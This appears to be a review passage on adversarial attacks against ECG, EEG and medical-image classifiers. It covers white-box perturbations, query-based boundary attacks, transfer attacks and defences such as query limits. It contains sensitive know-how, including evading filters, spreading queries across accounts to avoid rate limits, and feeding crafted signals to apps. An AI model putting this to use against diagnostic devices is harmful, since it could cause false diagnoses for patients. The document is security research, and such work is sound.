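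The cardiologists noticed something in the traces and attributed it to instrument noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that it did not affect the readings because most of the changes were in the valleys of the trace, while the cardiologists relied on the gaps between peaks. The altered recordings therefore meet the definition of adversarial examples even though a specialist could see the change.

### Attacking a signal while a device records it

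In a Type II attack, the attacker adds the perturbation to the live signal from near the patient. Earlier researchers had used electromagnetic interference to disturb the measurements of cardiac devices, and Chen and colleagues propose to send a calculated perturbation in the same way. The attacker has to prepare the perturbation in advance, so its timing will be off. The device will also filter it.

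Even a small timing error can ruin an attack. The toy classifier described earlier has weights of 1, −2 and 1, and the perturbation (+0.05, −0.05, +0.05) raises its score from −0.1 to 0.1. If the perturbation is shifted one sample later, with the last value wrapping round to the front, it becomes (+0.05, +0.05, −0.05). The score then falls from −0.1 to −0.2, so the perturbation moves the score further towards the correct label.

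Chen and colleagues deal with timing by a method from image recognition. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make objects that a classifier would get wrong from any angle. Ordinary adversarial images often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), includes such changes in the optimisation. The attacker picks a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations or added noise, and looks for the input $x'$ that maximises

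$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

The first term is the average log-probability of the target label $y_t$ after a random transformation. The second is the average visible difference, weighted by $\lambda$. Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a large network, so at each step the program draws a few random transformations and follows the gradient averaged over them.

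For an ECG, the main transformation is a random shift in time. EOT does not work against the toy classifier, because any perturbation's effects on the score cancel out over the three possible shifts. A convolutional network is easier to attack with EOT, because a pattern that activates its sliding filters in one place can often activate them in another.

Chen and colleagues handle filtering inside the optimisation too. At each step they convert the perturbation into frequencies, remove everything below 0.05 Hz and at the mains frequencies of 50 and 60 Hz, and convert it back. They also keep the average difference from the original between a lower and an upper limit. A lower limit is unusual, since attackers normally want the smallest change that works, but they wanted the perturbation to be large enough to work at most shifts and on other recordings of the same class. Athalye and colleagues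 had found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to withstand a wider range of transformations.

With four classes, there are 12 pairs of a true class and a target label. For each pair, Chen and colleagues took 10 recordings and computed one perturbation from each, covering the full 30 seconds. They tested each perturbation with two filters. One was the filter used in the optimisation, and the other combined two types common in ECG processing, a high-pass filter at 0.05 Hz and notches at 50 and 60 Hz. They added each filtered perturbation to 100 other recordings from the same class at 200 random shifts, which gives 200,000 trials per pair for each filter, though with only ten different perturbations.

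The success rate was between 97.45% and 100% for every pair. It was lowest for making noisy recordings look normal and at least 99.96% for making AF look normal. A perturbation computed from somebody else's recording of the same rhythm would usually work, so an attacker with the network's parameters would not need a recording of the victim's own heart.

Thirty seconds is a long time to interfere with a signal from close by, so Chen and colleagues also tried shorter perturbations, down to 5 seconds. For most class pairs, the success rate fell a lot. It barely changed when they turned AF, normal or noisy recordings into "other rhythm", perhaps because that class covers many different signals. It also fell more slowly when the target was AF, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because the network labels a whole recording as AF even if only part of it looks like AF. That would make a false alarm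 easier to cause than a missed case, since an attacker who wants to hide AF would have to disguise the whole recording.

The claim that these perturbations resist filtering holds only for fairly weak filters. KardiaMobile, the device that made the recordings, has a stronger filter that removes everything above 40 Hz. Chen and colleagues added their perturbations after that step, and their own filters would let through a 45 Hz or a 100 Hz wave. A perturbation that had to pass through KardiaMobile's filter would keep much less of its spectrum.

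The study with cardiologists covered only Type I attacks. Type II perturbations had to meet a minimum size, and nobody checked whether a cardiologist would still read the altered traces correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore showed that Type II perturbations fool the network, but not that they produce adversarial examples.

Chen and colleagues also did not inject anything into a device. They explain that they lacked equipment such as a patient simulator, which plays an artificial heartbeat into a monitor. Athalye and colleagues did test their attack on physical objects. The classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle, the target they had chosen, in 82 of 100 photographs, but it labelled their baseball as an espresso in only 59. It gave most of the other photographs wrong labels that they had not chosen. They had modelled camera noise, lighting and printing errors in advance,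 whereas Chen and colleagues had modelled only shifts and two kinds of filter.

### Had the network already seen these recordings?

Chen and colleagues attacked only recordings that the network had classified correctly, drawn from a set of 6,081. That set comes from the same public recordings that Andreotti and colleagues used for training. In cross-validation, Andreotti and colleagues trained each network on about four fifths of the recordings and kept the rest for checking, but they do not say how they trained the models they released. Most of the attacked recordings were probably training data, and possibly all of them were.

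This overlap would be a serious flaw in a measurement of accuracy. It matters less for an attack, because networks tend to be more confident about recordings they were trained on, which should make those recordings harder to attack. Chen and colleagues do say that their perturbations generalise to unseen examples, but "unseen" here means only that the examples were not used to create the perturbations, and the network had probably been trained on most of them.

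The figure of 6,081 is also lower than it should be. It includes 3,886 normal recordings, about three quarters of those in the public data. But Andreotti and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.90 for normal rhythm, which requires correctly classifying at least 82% of the normal recordings. Either Chen and colleagues did not start from all 8,528 recordings, or the network performed worse for them than for the people who built it, possibly because they cut or normalised the signals differently.

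### Would the original fail too?

Chen and colleagues never tested a perturbation on the original model. A hurried reader could conclude that they did, because they write that they applied their attacks to "the DNN-based arrhythmia classification system" and cite the original and the reproduction side by side. They also tested none of the FDA-cleared products from AliveCor and Biofourmis that their introduction mentions.

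The claim that somebody with the original model's parameters could compute adversarial examples for it is separate from the claim that a perturbation computed on the reproduction would also make the original misclassify.

There is a good case for the first claim. The reproduction follows the original's design, and the attack does not depend on having four classes or a particular sensor. An attacker would only need to compute new gradients. Neither team describes training its network to resist attacks. The network that Han and colleagues attacked had a different design and was also easy to fool, so the weakness is unlikely to come from a mistake made in Oxford. A larger and better dataset is not much reassurance either, since good accuracy on ordinary recordings did not protect the other networks. The original is very likely vulnerable too, though only a test could settle it.

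In *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms*, the original developers (Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) described a later version of the network, with 12 classes and 91,232 recordings. They also trained the same design from scratch on the PhysioNet 2017 recordings, without adjusting it, and reached an average F1 of 0.83 on the hidden test set. The design therefore works well on these data when its own developers train it, and a PhysioNet network from them would be a better stand-in than the Oxford one. It still wouldn't have the parameters of the network trained on Zio Patch recordings.

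The second claim is much weaker, as the difference in sampling rates shows. Suppose a perturbation consists of two waves of equal height, one at 20 Hz and one at 120 Hz. The reproduction takes input at 300 samples a second, which can carry frequencies up to 150 Hz, so it receives both waves. The original takes input at 200 samples a second, which can carry nothing above 100 Hz. Proper resampling first filters out the 120 Hz wave, removing half of the perturbation's energy. Without this filter, the 120 Hz wave would appear in the resampled recording as a false 80 Hz wave. In either case, the original receives a different perturbation from the one the attacker computed.

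Resampling would remove less of a smooth perturbation. The smoothness metric penalises the 120 Hz wave about 21 times as heavily as the 20 Hz wave, so a search that uses it will tend to put most of the perturbation at low frequencies, which resampling preserves. But resampling also shortens each cycle of the 20 Hz wave from 15 samples at 300 Hz to 10 samples at 200 Hz. The filters in both networks are 16 samples long, so a first-layer filter covers about one cycle in the reproduction and 1.6 cycles in the original. The attacker tuned the perturbation to the reproduction's filters, which were trained on signals sampled at 300 Hz.

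Other differences are harder to quantify. The KardiaMobile records between the two hands, whereas Hannun and colleagues describe the Zio signal as a modified lead II, so the same heartbeat has a different shape in each. Chen and colleagues kept the mean and variance of the altered recording fixed so that normalisation would not undo the attack, but the original model normalises in some other way that its developers didn't specify. Half of the 12 class pairs involve "other rhythm", a class the original model does not have.

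Success also means something different for the original model, which gives about 23 labels for a 30-second recording. A single wrong label might be enough to raise a false alarm, but to make a recording of continuous AF look normal, an attacker would have to change every label. EOT with random shifts could help with this, but Chen and colleagues optimised for one label per recording.

The best argument for the second claim is that the Type II perturbations worked on recordings that were not used to compute them. They must exploit something common to a whole class of recordings, and another network might have learned to rely on the same thing. Attacks do sometimes transfer between models in this way, but measuring how often they do so for ECGs requires experiments with at least two models, and Chen and colleagues used only one. A perturbation might also transfer because it is large enough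 to imitate the target rhythm. A cardiologist might then misread the trace too, and it would no longer be an adversarial example.

Anyone testing the attack on the original model would first have to check how that model labels the clean recordings. ECG networks often do worse on data from a new source, as Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro (2024) note, so the original might mislabel some KardiaMobile recordings even without an attack. Counting those errors as successful attacks would exaggerate how well the perturbation transferred. Recordings from the Zio Patch would avoid the problem, but those are private too.

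Even if an attack succeeded on the original network, it would not have been tested on a product. Hannun and colleagues write that their network needs validation in clinical trials, and that clinical use may require further processing of its output. They also note that running it over a long recording would produce many false positives, even without an attacker.

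## An attack that sees only the diagnosis, and the number of queries it needs

Chen and colleagues needed the Oxford network's parameters to compute their perturbations. Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, attacked the same network using only the diagnosis it returned, without its parameters, gradients or class scores. They repeatedly submitted a signal, read the diagnosis and changed the signal slightly. This worked, but it took more than 30,000 queries per recording on average. Whether an attacker could make that many queries depends much more on the product than on the network.

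### Moving along the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of signals at which its label switches from one class to another. Lam and colleagues used the boundary attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge had devised for images. It starts from a recording other than the victim's that already gets the label the attacker wants, and moves it towards the victim's recording for as long as that label holds. Gradient attacks usually start from the victim's recording and search for a change that takes it out of the correct class.

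The toy classifier described earlier, with the score $x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 + 0.5$, shows why moving in a straight line isn't enough. Suppose the victim's signal is the same normal one, (0.1, 0.4, 0.1), and the attacker starts from (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), which scores 0.7 and is labeled AF. On the straight line between them, the label switches at (0.2, 0.4, 0.1), a distance of 0.1 from the victim's signal. The closest point on the boundary is at about (0.117, 0.367, 0.117), only 0.041 away from the victim's signal. An attacker with the gradient could move there directly, but one who sees only labels has to find it by trial and error.

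Let $v$ be the victim's recording and $x_i$ the attacker's current signal. At each step the program draws random noise $\eta$ and removes the part of it that points towards or away from $v$. It then takes a sideways step:

$$\tilde{x} = v + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}\left((x_i - v) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}{\lVert \eta\rVert}\,\eta\right)$$

Because the noise is at right angles to $x_i - v$, the new signal $\tilde{x}$ is exactly as far from $v$ as the old one. The program then moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the victim's recording:

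$$x_{i+1} = \tilde{x} + \beta\,(v - \tilde{x})$$

If the classifier still returns the target label, the program keeps $x_{i+1}$. Otherwise it goes back to $x_i$ and draws new noise. Each kept step shortens the distance by the fraction $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.01$ it takes 69 kept steps to halve the distance. The program raises $\gamma$ and $\beta$ when steps succeed too often and lowers them when they fail too often.

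Random noise makes an ECG trace look jagged, so Lam and colleagues smooth the noise before each step with a Hanning window, a weighted average over neighbouring samples whose weights fall off towards both ends. They first tried a window of 5 samples on all their recordings, but it smoothed the noise too little. They then took the ten pairs with the worst smoothness scores and lengthened the window until the average score stopped improving, at 41 samples, or 137 milliseconds. This window halves the amplitude of a 7.5 Hz wave and lets very little through above 15 Hz. Finding the right length took additional queries, which an attacker on a real service would also have to make.

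### The 120 pairs

Lam and colleagues used only PhysioNet 2017 recordings that the network classified correctly. For each of the 12 combinations of true and target class, they drew ten pairs of recordings at random. They then ran Chen and colleagues' white-box attack for comparison.

| | Boundary attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean $L_2$ distance from the original | 10.86 | 28.49 |
| Mean smoothness score (lower is smoother) | 0.0171 | 0.0204 |
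| Success as judged with two physicians | 98.3% | 100% |
| Mean number of queries | 31,564 | not applicable |

An attack counted as a success if the network gave the target label and the physicians put the altered trace in the same class as the original. The boundary attack always meets the first condition, because it starts from a trace that already gets the target label and rejects every step that loses it. The 98.3% success rate (118 of 120) therefore measures how well the physicians could still read the traces. In both failures, the original recording was an "other" rhythm and the target label was noise.

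Some of the successful attacks came close to forging an ECG rather than just fooling the classifier. One original ECG contained a premature beat, recognisable by its abnormal P wave. The attack made that P wave look more like the others, and the network changed its label from "other" to "normal". The physicians could still pick out the abnormal wave, but a slightly larger change might have removed the evidence they relied on.

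Lam and colleagues write that their attack outperforms the white-box one. But anyone who has the parameters can also run the boundary attack on their own computer, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as good. The two attacks had different objectives. The boundary attack reduces the $L_2$ distance at every successful step, while Chen and colleagues' smoothness metric hardly limits size. For example, a slow wave with one cycle every ten seconds and an amplitude of 0.42 standard deviations has an $L_2$ norm of about 28, close to the white-box average, but a smoothness score of only 0.0000004.

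This doesn't explain why the boundary attack also did better on smoothness. Perhaps the white-box search stopped before it found the best solution. The score of 0.0171 is also surprisingly high. White noise with an $L_2$ norm of 10.86 would score about 0.026, and noise filtered to below 15 Hz should be far smoother. The score grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so a few difficult pairs may account for much of the average.

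### Eight hours or eleven days

Lam and colleagues call their number of queries fairly minimal. It is small for a boundary attack, which often needs hundreds of thousands of queries according to *FP-ZOO*, a paper on attacking image classifiers. The smoothing probably helps by leaving far fewer directions to try. A 30-second signal with nothing above 15 Hz has only about 900 values that can vary independently, compared with 9,000 samples in the recording.

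Still, 31,564 queries take about 8.8 hours if a service accepts files and answers one query per second. If every query has to be a 30-second recording through the sensor, they take about 263 hours, or 11 days without a break. That gives the attacker one altered version of one recording, and the next recording needs a new search.

The sensor also makes each answer less reliable. At an $L_2$ distance of 10.86, the perturbation's typical size is about 0.11 standard deviations per sample. On a trace with a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, a step that shortens this distance by 1% changes a typical sample by about 0.2 microvolts. Ordinary electrode noise is much larger, so the same signal could get the target label on one try but not on the next. The attacker would have to repeat queries and take a majority vote, or stop the search further from the victim's recording. Lam and colleagues had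 neither problem because they submitted exact numbers to a network on their own computers.

The boundary attack depends only on whether the label is the target, so an app with three possible results is as useful to it as one with fourteen. An "inconclusive" result counts as a failed step, but such results could block part of the path from the starting recording to the victim's. An equal mixture of two recordings, each at 70 beats a minute, contains both sets of beats, and software might count up to 140. Apple's app reported AF only up to 120, so an attacker aiming for AF might have to choose a starting recording whose beats nearly line up with the victim's.

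### Attacks with fewer queries

Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, put a cap on the number of queries. They trained their own copy of Hannun and colleagues' design on the PhysioNet 2017 recordings and attacked it with HopSkipJumpAttack, a more efficient successor to the boundary attack. It first mixes the starting recording and the victim's recording, and halves the interval between them repeatedly to find where the label switches. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. It then tries a batch of small random changes $u_b$ around that point and combines the answers into an estimate of the gradient:

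$$\hat{g} \propto \sum_{b=1}^{B} \big(\phi(x + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi}\big)\,u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 if the classifier returns the target label and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar{\phi}$ is its average over the batch, and $\delta$ is the size of the changes. The estimate is weighted towards changes that keep the target label and away from the others. The attack steps in the estimated direction, further into the target class, and then searches for the boundary again. The boundary attack uses each query only to decide whether to keep one step, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack combines a hundred or more answers to choose a direction.

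| Query limit | Time at 30 seconds per query | Pairs | Median $L_2$ distance | Smallest $L_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 21 hours | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 42 hours | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 83 hours | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 125 hours | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

Doubling the limit from 2,500 to 5,000 hardly changed the median distance, but the largest limit roughly halved it. These distances can't be compared with those of Lam and colleagues, because Nemoto and colleagues don't say how they scaled the signals.

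They conclude that anyone who can query an undefended public model thousands of times can create an adversarial ECG that a human can't tell from the original. Their evidence is rather thin, because no clinician looked at the traces and only the closest example in a batch was practically indistinguishable from its original. They describe the median examples at the two lower limits as noticeable next to the original, and those at the two higher limits as ones a reader might dismiss as noise. They also chose recordings by the network's label rather than the correct one, so the network may have misclassified some of them before the attack. An attacker who can use any recording can pick the easiest, but one with a particular victim has to expect a result nearer the median.

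As a defence, Nemoto and colleagues suggest identifying patients and limiting how often each may query the model. Even at 100 queries a day, more than any patient needs, the average attack by Lam and colleagues would take more than ten months. But a strict limit or a fee could shut out people who need the service, and, as Nemoto and colleagues point out, an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Logging could help detect this, because successive queries late in a boundary attack are almost identical, far more alike than two recordings of the same heart could be. A service that compares uploads across accounts should be able to spot thousands of such queries, unless the attacker disguises them, which would make the search less efficient.

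For EEG, the lowest query counts come from attacks that don't search separately for each recording. In *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019) used their queries to train a substitute network, which could then be used to attack further recordings without more queries. To make each new training signal, they took two signals with different labels, used the substitute to find a point between them near its decision boundary, and moved sideways from there so that the new signals wouldn't cluster. They queried the target only to label the finished signals. After 400 queries, the balanced accuracy of one target network on a two-class task fell from 72.7% to 54.6% when the substitute had the same design, but only to 71.8% with one of the other designs. In another test, 3,000 queries did about as much damage as 6,200 with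 an older method.

Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, allow an attacker 1,000 tries per run against systems that identify people by their EEG, with only "accept" or "reject" as feedback. At one try per second, a run takes about 17 minutes. Their program chooses among eight kinds of change, such as added noise or a stronger coupling between two channels, and increasingly favours those that have worked. However, impersonating someone is a different goal from changing a diagnosis while a doctor's reading stays the same. *SAFE* (2026) tests brain-computer interface models with RayS, a hard-label attack that moves every sample of the signal by the same amount. RayS saves queries by searching only for whether each sample should move up or down, first in large blocks and then in smaller ones. The attack in *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) sends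 no queries to the target.

Work on images suggests that attacks on ECG classifiers could need fewer queries than they do now. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) speeds up the early part of the search, when the signal is still far from the victim's and careful estimates of the decision boundary waste queries. But even a tenth of the queries that Lam and colleagues reported would take 26 hours of continuous recording through a sensor.

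### Querying a private copy

An attacker with a private copy of the classifier could avoid most of these limits. If the classifier runs on the phone or in the device, a buyer may be able to extract it and feed it files directly. At 100 queries a second, 31,564 queries take about five minutes, and the company sees none of them. A buyer who can extract the classifier might also be able to read its parameters, and would then not need a query attack.

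Buying a product doesn't always provide such a copy. If the app sends recordings to a server for classification, the buyer only gets an account, and the company can still count the queries. If the software runs locally but accepts only live recordings, the company can't log the queries, but each one still takes 30 seconds. Several devices could run queries in parallel, since the changes in a HopSkipJumpAttack batch don't depend on one another. The KardiaMobile pad that Li and colleagues describe sends its signal to the phone as sound, so in principle an attacker could play computed ECGs to the app through a loudspeaker, without using electrodes.

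The copy has to match the victim's version closely. A boundary attack ends with an input just inside the wrong class, so a software update that shifts the boundary slightly may restore the correct label. The attacker can allow for this by stopping earlier, but the perturbation will be larger.

An attacker with a matching copy of the victim's system can run the search on the copy, then send the victim's system one altered recording instead of 31,564 queries. Limiting queries to the victim's system doesn't prevent this. But the attacker still needs the victim's recording before starting the search, and must replace it with the altered version before the system classifies it.

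## When an attack on one model works on another

A boundary attack has to query the target thousands of times for every recording it alters. An attacker can avoid this with a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate and then using it on the target. It works only if the two models make a mistake on the same altered signal, which depends on how much they have in common. (In ECG research, "transferability" can also mean how well a model adapts to recordings from a new hospital. That is a separate matter, and a model that adapts well may still be easy to attack.)

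### Three EEG networks and three levels of access

The survey *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020) credits Zhang and Wu with the first study of adversarial attacks on EEG-based brain-computer interfaces. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019), they attacked three convolutional networks: EEGNet, which has only about 1,000 parameters; the much larger DeepCNN; and ShallowCNN, a shallow version of DeepCNN. They trained each network on three tasks. The P300 task, which has two classes, was to tell from a second of EEG whether a flashed picture was the one the user was looking for. The error task, also with two classes, was to recognise the brain's response to feedback about an error. The motor imagery task was to tell which of four movements someone was imagining: moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue.

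Zhang and Wu define three levels of access by what the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker has the architecture and parameters, a grey-box attacker has the training data but neither the architecture nor the parameters, and a black-box attacker has none of these but can submit inputs and see the outputs. At every level, the attacker can also change the signal with a "jamming module" between the preprocessing and the classifier, so the perturbation never has to pass through the filters.

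The attack is a version of FGSM that replaces the true label, which an attacker may not know, with the label that the attacker's model predicts. It is untargeted, so it succeeds if it causes any wrong label. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the perturbation was 0.1 for the two-class tasks and 0.05 for motor imagery. In the P300 data, 0.1 is a hundredth of the range the network accepts, and the perturbation's amplitude is about a tenth of the signal's.

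The grey-box attacker trains a substitute network on the target's training data and uses that network to compute the perturbation. Zhang and Wu tried every combination of the three designs for substitute and target, since the attacker would have to guess which one the target uses.

The black-box attacker starts with EEG from people whose data was not used to train the target (one person for P300, two for each of the other tasks). The attacker submits these signals to the target and trains a substitute on the labels it returns. Next, the attacker shifts every sample of each signal by 0.5 in the direction that raises the substitute's loss, submits the new signals to the target for labeling, adds them to the training set and trains the substitute again. Zhang and Wu did this twice, doubling the training set each time. If they used all 1,152 motor imagery signals from the two people, the target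 labeled 4,608 signals. Three quarters of those were computed rather than recorded from a person, so a real attacker would need some way to feed files to the classifier.

The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the three networks and the three tasks. Guessing would give about 42%.

| How the target was trained and tested | No attack | White-box | Substitute of the same design | Substitute of another design |
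|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box, one network per person | 72% | 25% | 35% | 54% |
| Grey-box, tested on a new person | 58% | 33% | 35% | 42% |
| Black-box, several people pooled | 68% | not tested | 41% | 48% |

Random noise of the same size hardly changed accuracy, but the white-box attack lowered it below chance. The attack pushes a signal away from whatever label the network gave it, so in a two-class task it also turns the network's mistakes into correct answers. DeepCNN's accuracy on the error task with new people fell from 67.2% to 32.8%, which is what would happen if the attack reversed every label. An accuracy of 33% can therefore mean that the attack worked on nearly every signal.

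When the attacker didn't have the target's parameters, the attack's success depended heavily on the substitute's design. In the tests where each person had a separate network, attacks made on substitutes with the same design as the target caused about four fifths of the white-box attack's drop in accuracy, while those made on a different design caused little more than a third. In Jiang and colleagues' later experiment, which needed fewer queries, design also mattered, and attacks using one substitute of a different design did almost no damage.

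The perturbations help explain why attacks transfer better between some models than others. On the P300 task, the perturbations for EEGNet had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz, and those for DeepCNN were only a little more spread out. Those for ShallowCNN were spread almost evenly over all times and frequencies. Attacks built on a DeepCNN substitute cut EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 79% to 30%, but those built on a ShallowCNN substitute cut it only to 65%.

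Attacks transferred better between other designs in the tests on new people, where they caused about 62% of the white-box drop in accuracy. Perhaps networks trained on pooled data rely less on one person's quirks and end up more alike. The black-box attacks lowered accuracy about as much as the grey-box ones, so access to the training data may have made little difference. But the two tests used different networks and test signals, and the black-box substitute had the advantage of being trained on the target's outputs.

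An adversarial example made for one model does not always transfer well to another that solves the same task. In the black-box test on the error task, examples made with a ShallowCNN substitute lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy only from 76% to 70%. Wu and colleagues write that such examples may fool the second model at a high success rate, which is too strong as a general rule.

Zhang and Wu also tested their perturbations on xDAWN+RG, a classifier that is not a neural network and had won a contest on the error data. On P300 inputs, each an average of ten responses, the classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 89% to between 55% and 70%, depending on the substitute model. Random noise alone lowered it to 78%, so only the drop below 78% is evidence of transfer.

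### Later tests on EEG and ECG

Newer papers don't always test for transfer. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) compares four EEG networks using only white-box attacks and lists transfer attacks as future work.

Wiedeman and Wang provide some indirect evidence of transfer between ECG classifiers. They computed each attack on one network and measured the accuracy of a whole ensemble. For independently trained networks, PGD with a perturbation limit of 10 lowered accuracy only from 83.8% to 72.5%, but a limit of 100 lowered it to 4.1%. One fooled network would probably not outweigh the others that often, so the larger perturbations must usually have fooled other networks too. These figures are not a transfer rate, however, because the ensemble includes the attacked network.

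Han and colleagues fooled a single network on most recordings with a perturbation limit of 10, though they attacked a different network. An attacker targeting an unknown network may therefore need a perturbation several times larger, which a cardiologist is more likely to notice.

Wiedeman and Wang's explanation is that training rewards a network for using any pattern that goes with a class, including patterns that mean nothing to a human and that a small change can destroy. Networks trained on the same task tend to learn the same patterns, even if their parameters have nothing in common. With a limit of 50, the ensembles' accuracy under PGD rose from 10.9% to 26.6% when Wiedeman and Wang trained the networks to have less correlated features, to 32.1% when they gave each network a different frequency band, and to 54.5% when they did both. Gains this large indicate that the attack depended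 on features the networks shared.

### Sensitivity, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a way to measure how much two models have in common for this purpose. Let $L$ be the target's loss and $\hat{L}$ the surrogate's. If the attacker can change the signal by a total $L_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$, the best single step on the surrogate follows its gradient:

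$$\hat{\delta} = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \hat{L}}{\lVert\nabla_x \hat{L}\rVert_2}$$

For a small change, the target's loss rises by roughly the product of this perturbation and the target's own gradient:

$$\Delta L \approx \hat{\delta}^{\top}\nabla_x L = \varepsilon \cdot \lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2 \cdot R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat{L}^{\top}\,\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x \hat{L}\rVert_2\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_2}$$

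The length of the target's gradient measures how sensitive the target is to changes in its input. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients, and measures how well the models are aligned. A white-box attack has $R = 1$, because the surrogate is the target. If $R$ is 0.6, a transfer attack raises the loss 60% as much as a white-box attack of the same size.

The two-sample signal (1, 0.5) illustrates both effects. Four linear classifiers output "AF" when the score is above zero, and all of them correctly label this signal "normal", with a score of −0.08. The attacker has access to the surrogate and a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The surrogate's weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the perturbation is (0.06, 0.08) and the altered signal is (1.06, 0.58).

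| Model | Score | Alignment $R$ | Score after the attack | Label after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 - 1.08$ | 1 | 0.02 | AF |
| Target A | $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 - 1.18$ | 0.96 | 0.016 | AF |
| Target B | $x_1 - 1.08$ | 0.6 | −0.02 | normal |
| Target C | $2x_1 - 2.08$ | 0.6 | 0.04 | AF |

The perturbation takes the signal across target A's boundary because A weights the two samples almost as the surrogate does. It doesn't cross target B's boundary, although that is just as close to the original signal, because B's score doesn't depend on the second sample, where the attacker made most of the change. Fooling B would require $\varepsilon$ above 0.133, compared with 0.08 for the surrogate. Target C's score doesn't depend on the second sample either, but it changes twice as fast as B's with the first, so the attack succeeds despite the poor alignment.

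In a long signal, even poor alignment can help an attacker. In the earlier example with 9,000 samples, the gradient's pattern had a roughly 95-fold advantage over random noise. A perturbation with an alignment of only 0.2 would keep a fifth of that advantage, or about 19-fold.

The formula can also explain why an attack may transfer from one model to another but not in the opposite direction. Zhang and Wu mention that other researchers had cited this asymmetry as a reason to doubt that similarity between models explains transfer. In Zhang and Wu's own results on motor imagery with one network per person, attacks using a DeepCNN substitute lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 67% to 48%, but attacks using an EEGNet substitute lowered DeepCNN's only from 53% to 51%. The cosine $R$ is the same in both directions, but sensitivity depends only on the target, so one model can be easier to fool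 than the other.

What the surrogate contributes is the variability of its loss. Suppose the attacker trains the surrogate again and again on different samples of the same kind of data. Demontis and colleagues measure how much its loss at a given input varies from one training set $D$ to the next:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat{L}^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[\hat{L}\big]^2$$

If $V$ is large, the loss peaks that an attack finds on one surrogate may be accidents of its training data, and there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation that leads to such a peak to work on the target. A simpler or more strongly regularised surrogate (one whose training penalises extreme parameters) usually has a smoother loss that varies less with the training data.

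They tested these ideas on telling handwritten eights from nines and on detecting Android malware, with targets ranging from linear classifiers to small neural networks. For the digits, they trained the surrogate and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images and did not query the target. Better-aligned surrogates produced perturbations more like those of a white-box attack. Simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data, but they needed larger and more visible changes.

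Those networks were small, and the advice to choose a simple surrogate is less certain for large ones. On a later image task, described below, a network of 16 layers was a better surrogate than versions with 11, 13 or 19. That doesn't refute Demontis and colleagues, because they measured complexity by the variability of the loss rather than the number of layers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) gives some support to the smoothness part of their argument. It describes an adjustment to image surrogates that made their loss surfaces flatter and their perturbations more transferable.

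An attacker without the target's gradients usually can't calculate $R$, but a manufacturer could use it to check how closely a public model matches its own private one. The manufacturer would still need to try the attack, because alignment on the original signal may not persist along a larger perturbation.

### Different patients, designs and starting points

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) varied the training data and the model design separately. They used images rather than signals, including retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph node tissue. The attacker wanted to cause any wrong diagnosis, and could change the network's input directly but could not query the target. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with changes to the input limited to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

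They split each training set in half by patient, so that a surrogate could learn either from the same patients as the target or from different ones. Results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), which for a two-class task is the chance that the model scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the model tends to score the healthy image higher.

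| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same patients | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other design, same patients | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other design, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Training the attacker's model on different patients weakened the attack on all three tasks when both models had the same design. Using a different design weakened the attack more than using different patients did on the X-rays and lymph nodes, and about as much on the retina images. With both differences, the attack still lowered the AUC by at least 0.10. When Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the same perturbations across each image, the AUC hardly changed, so the damage came from the pattern of the noise, not the amount.

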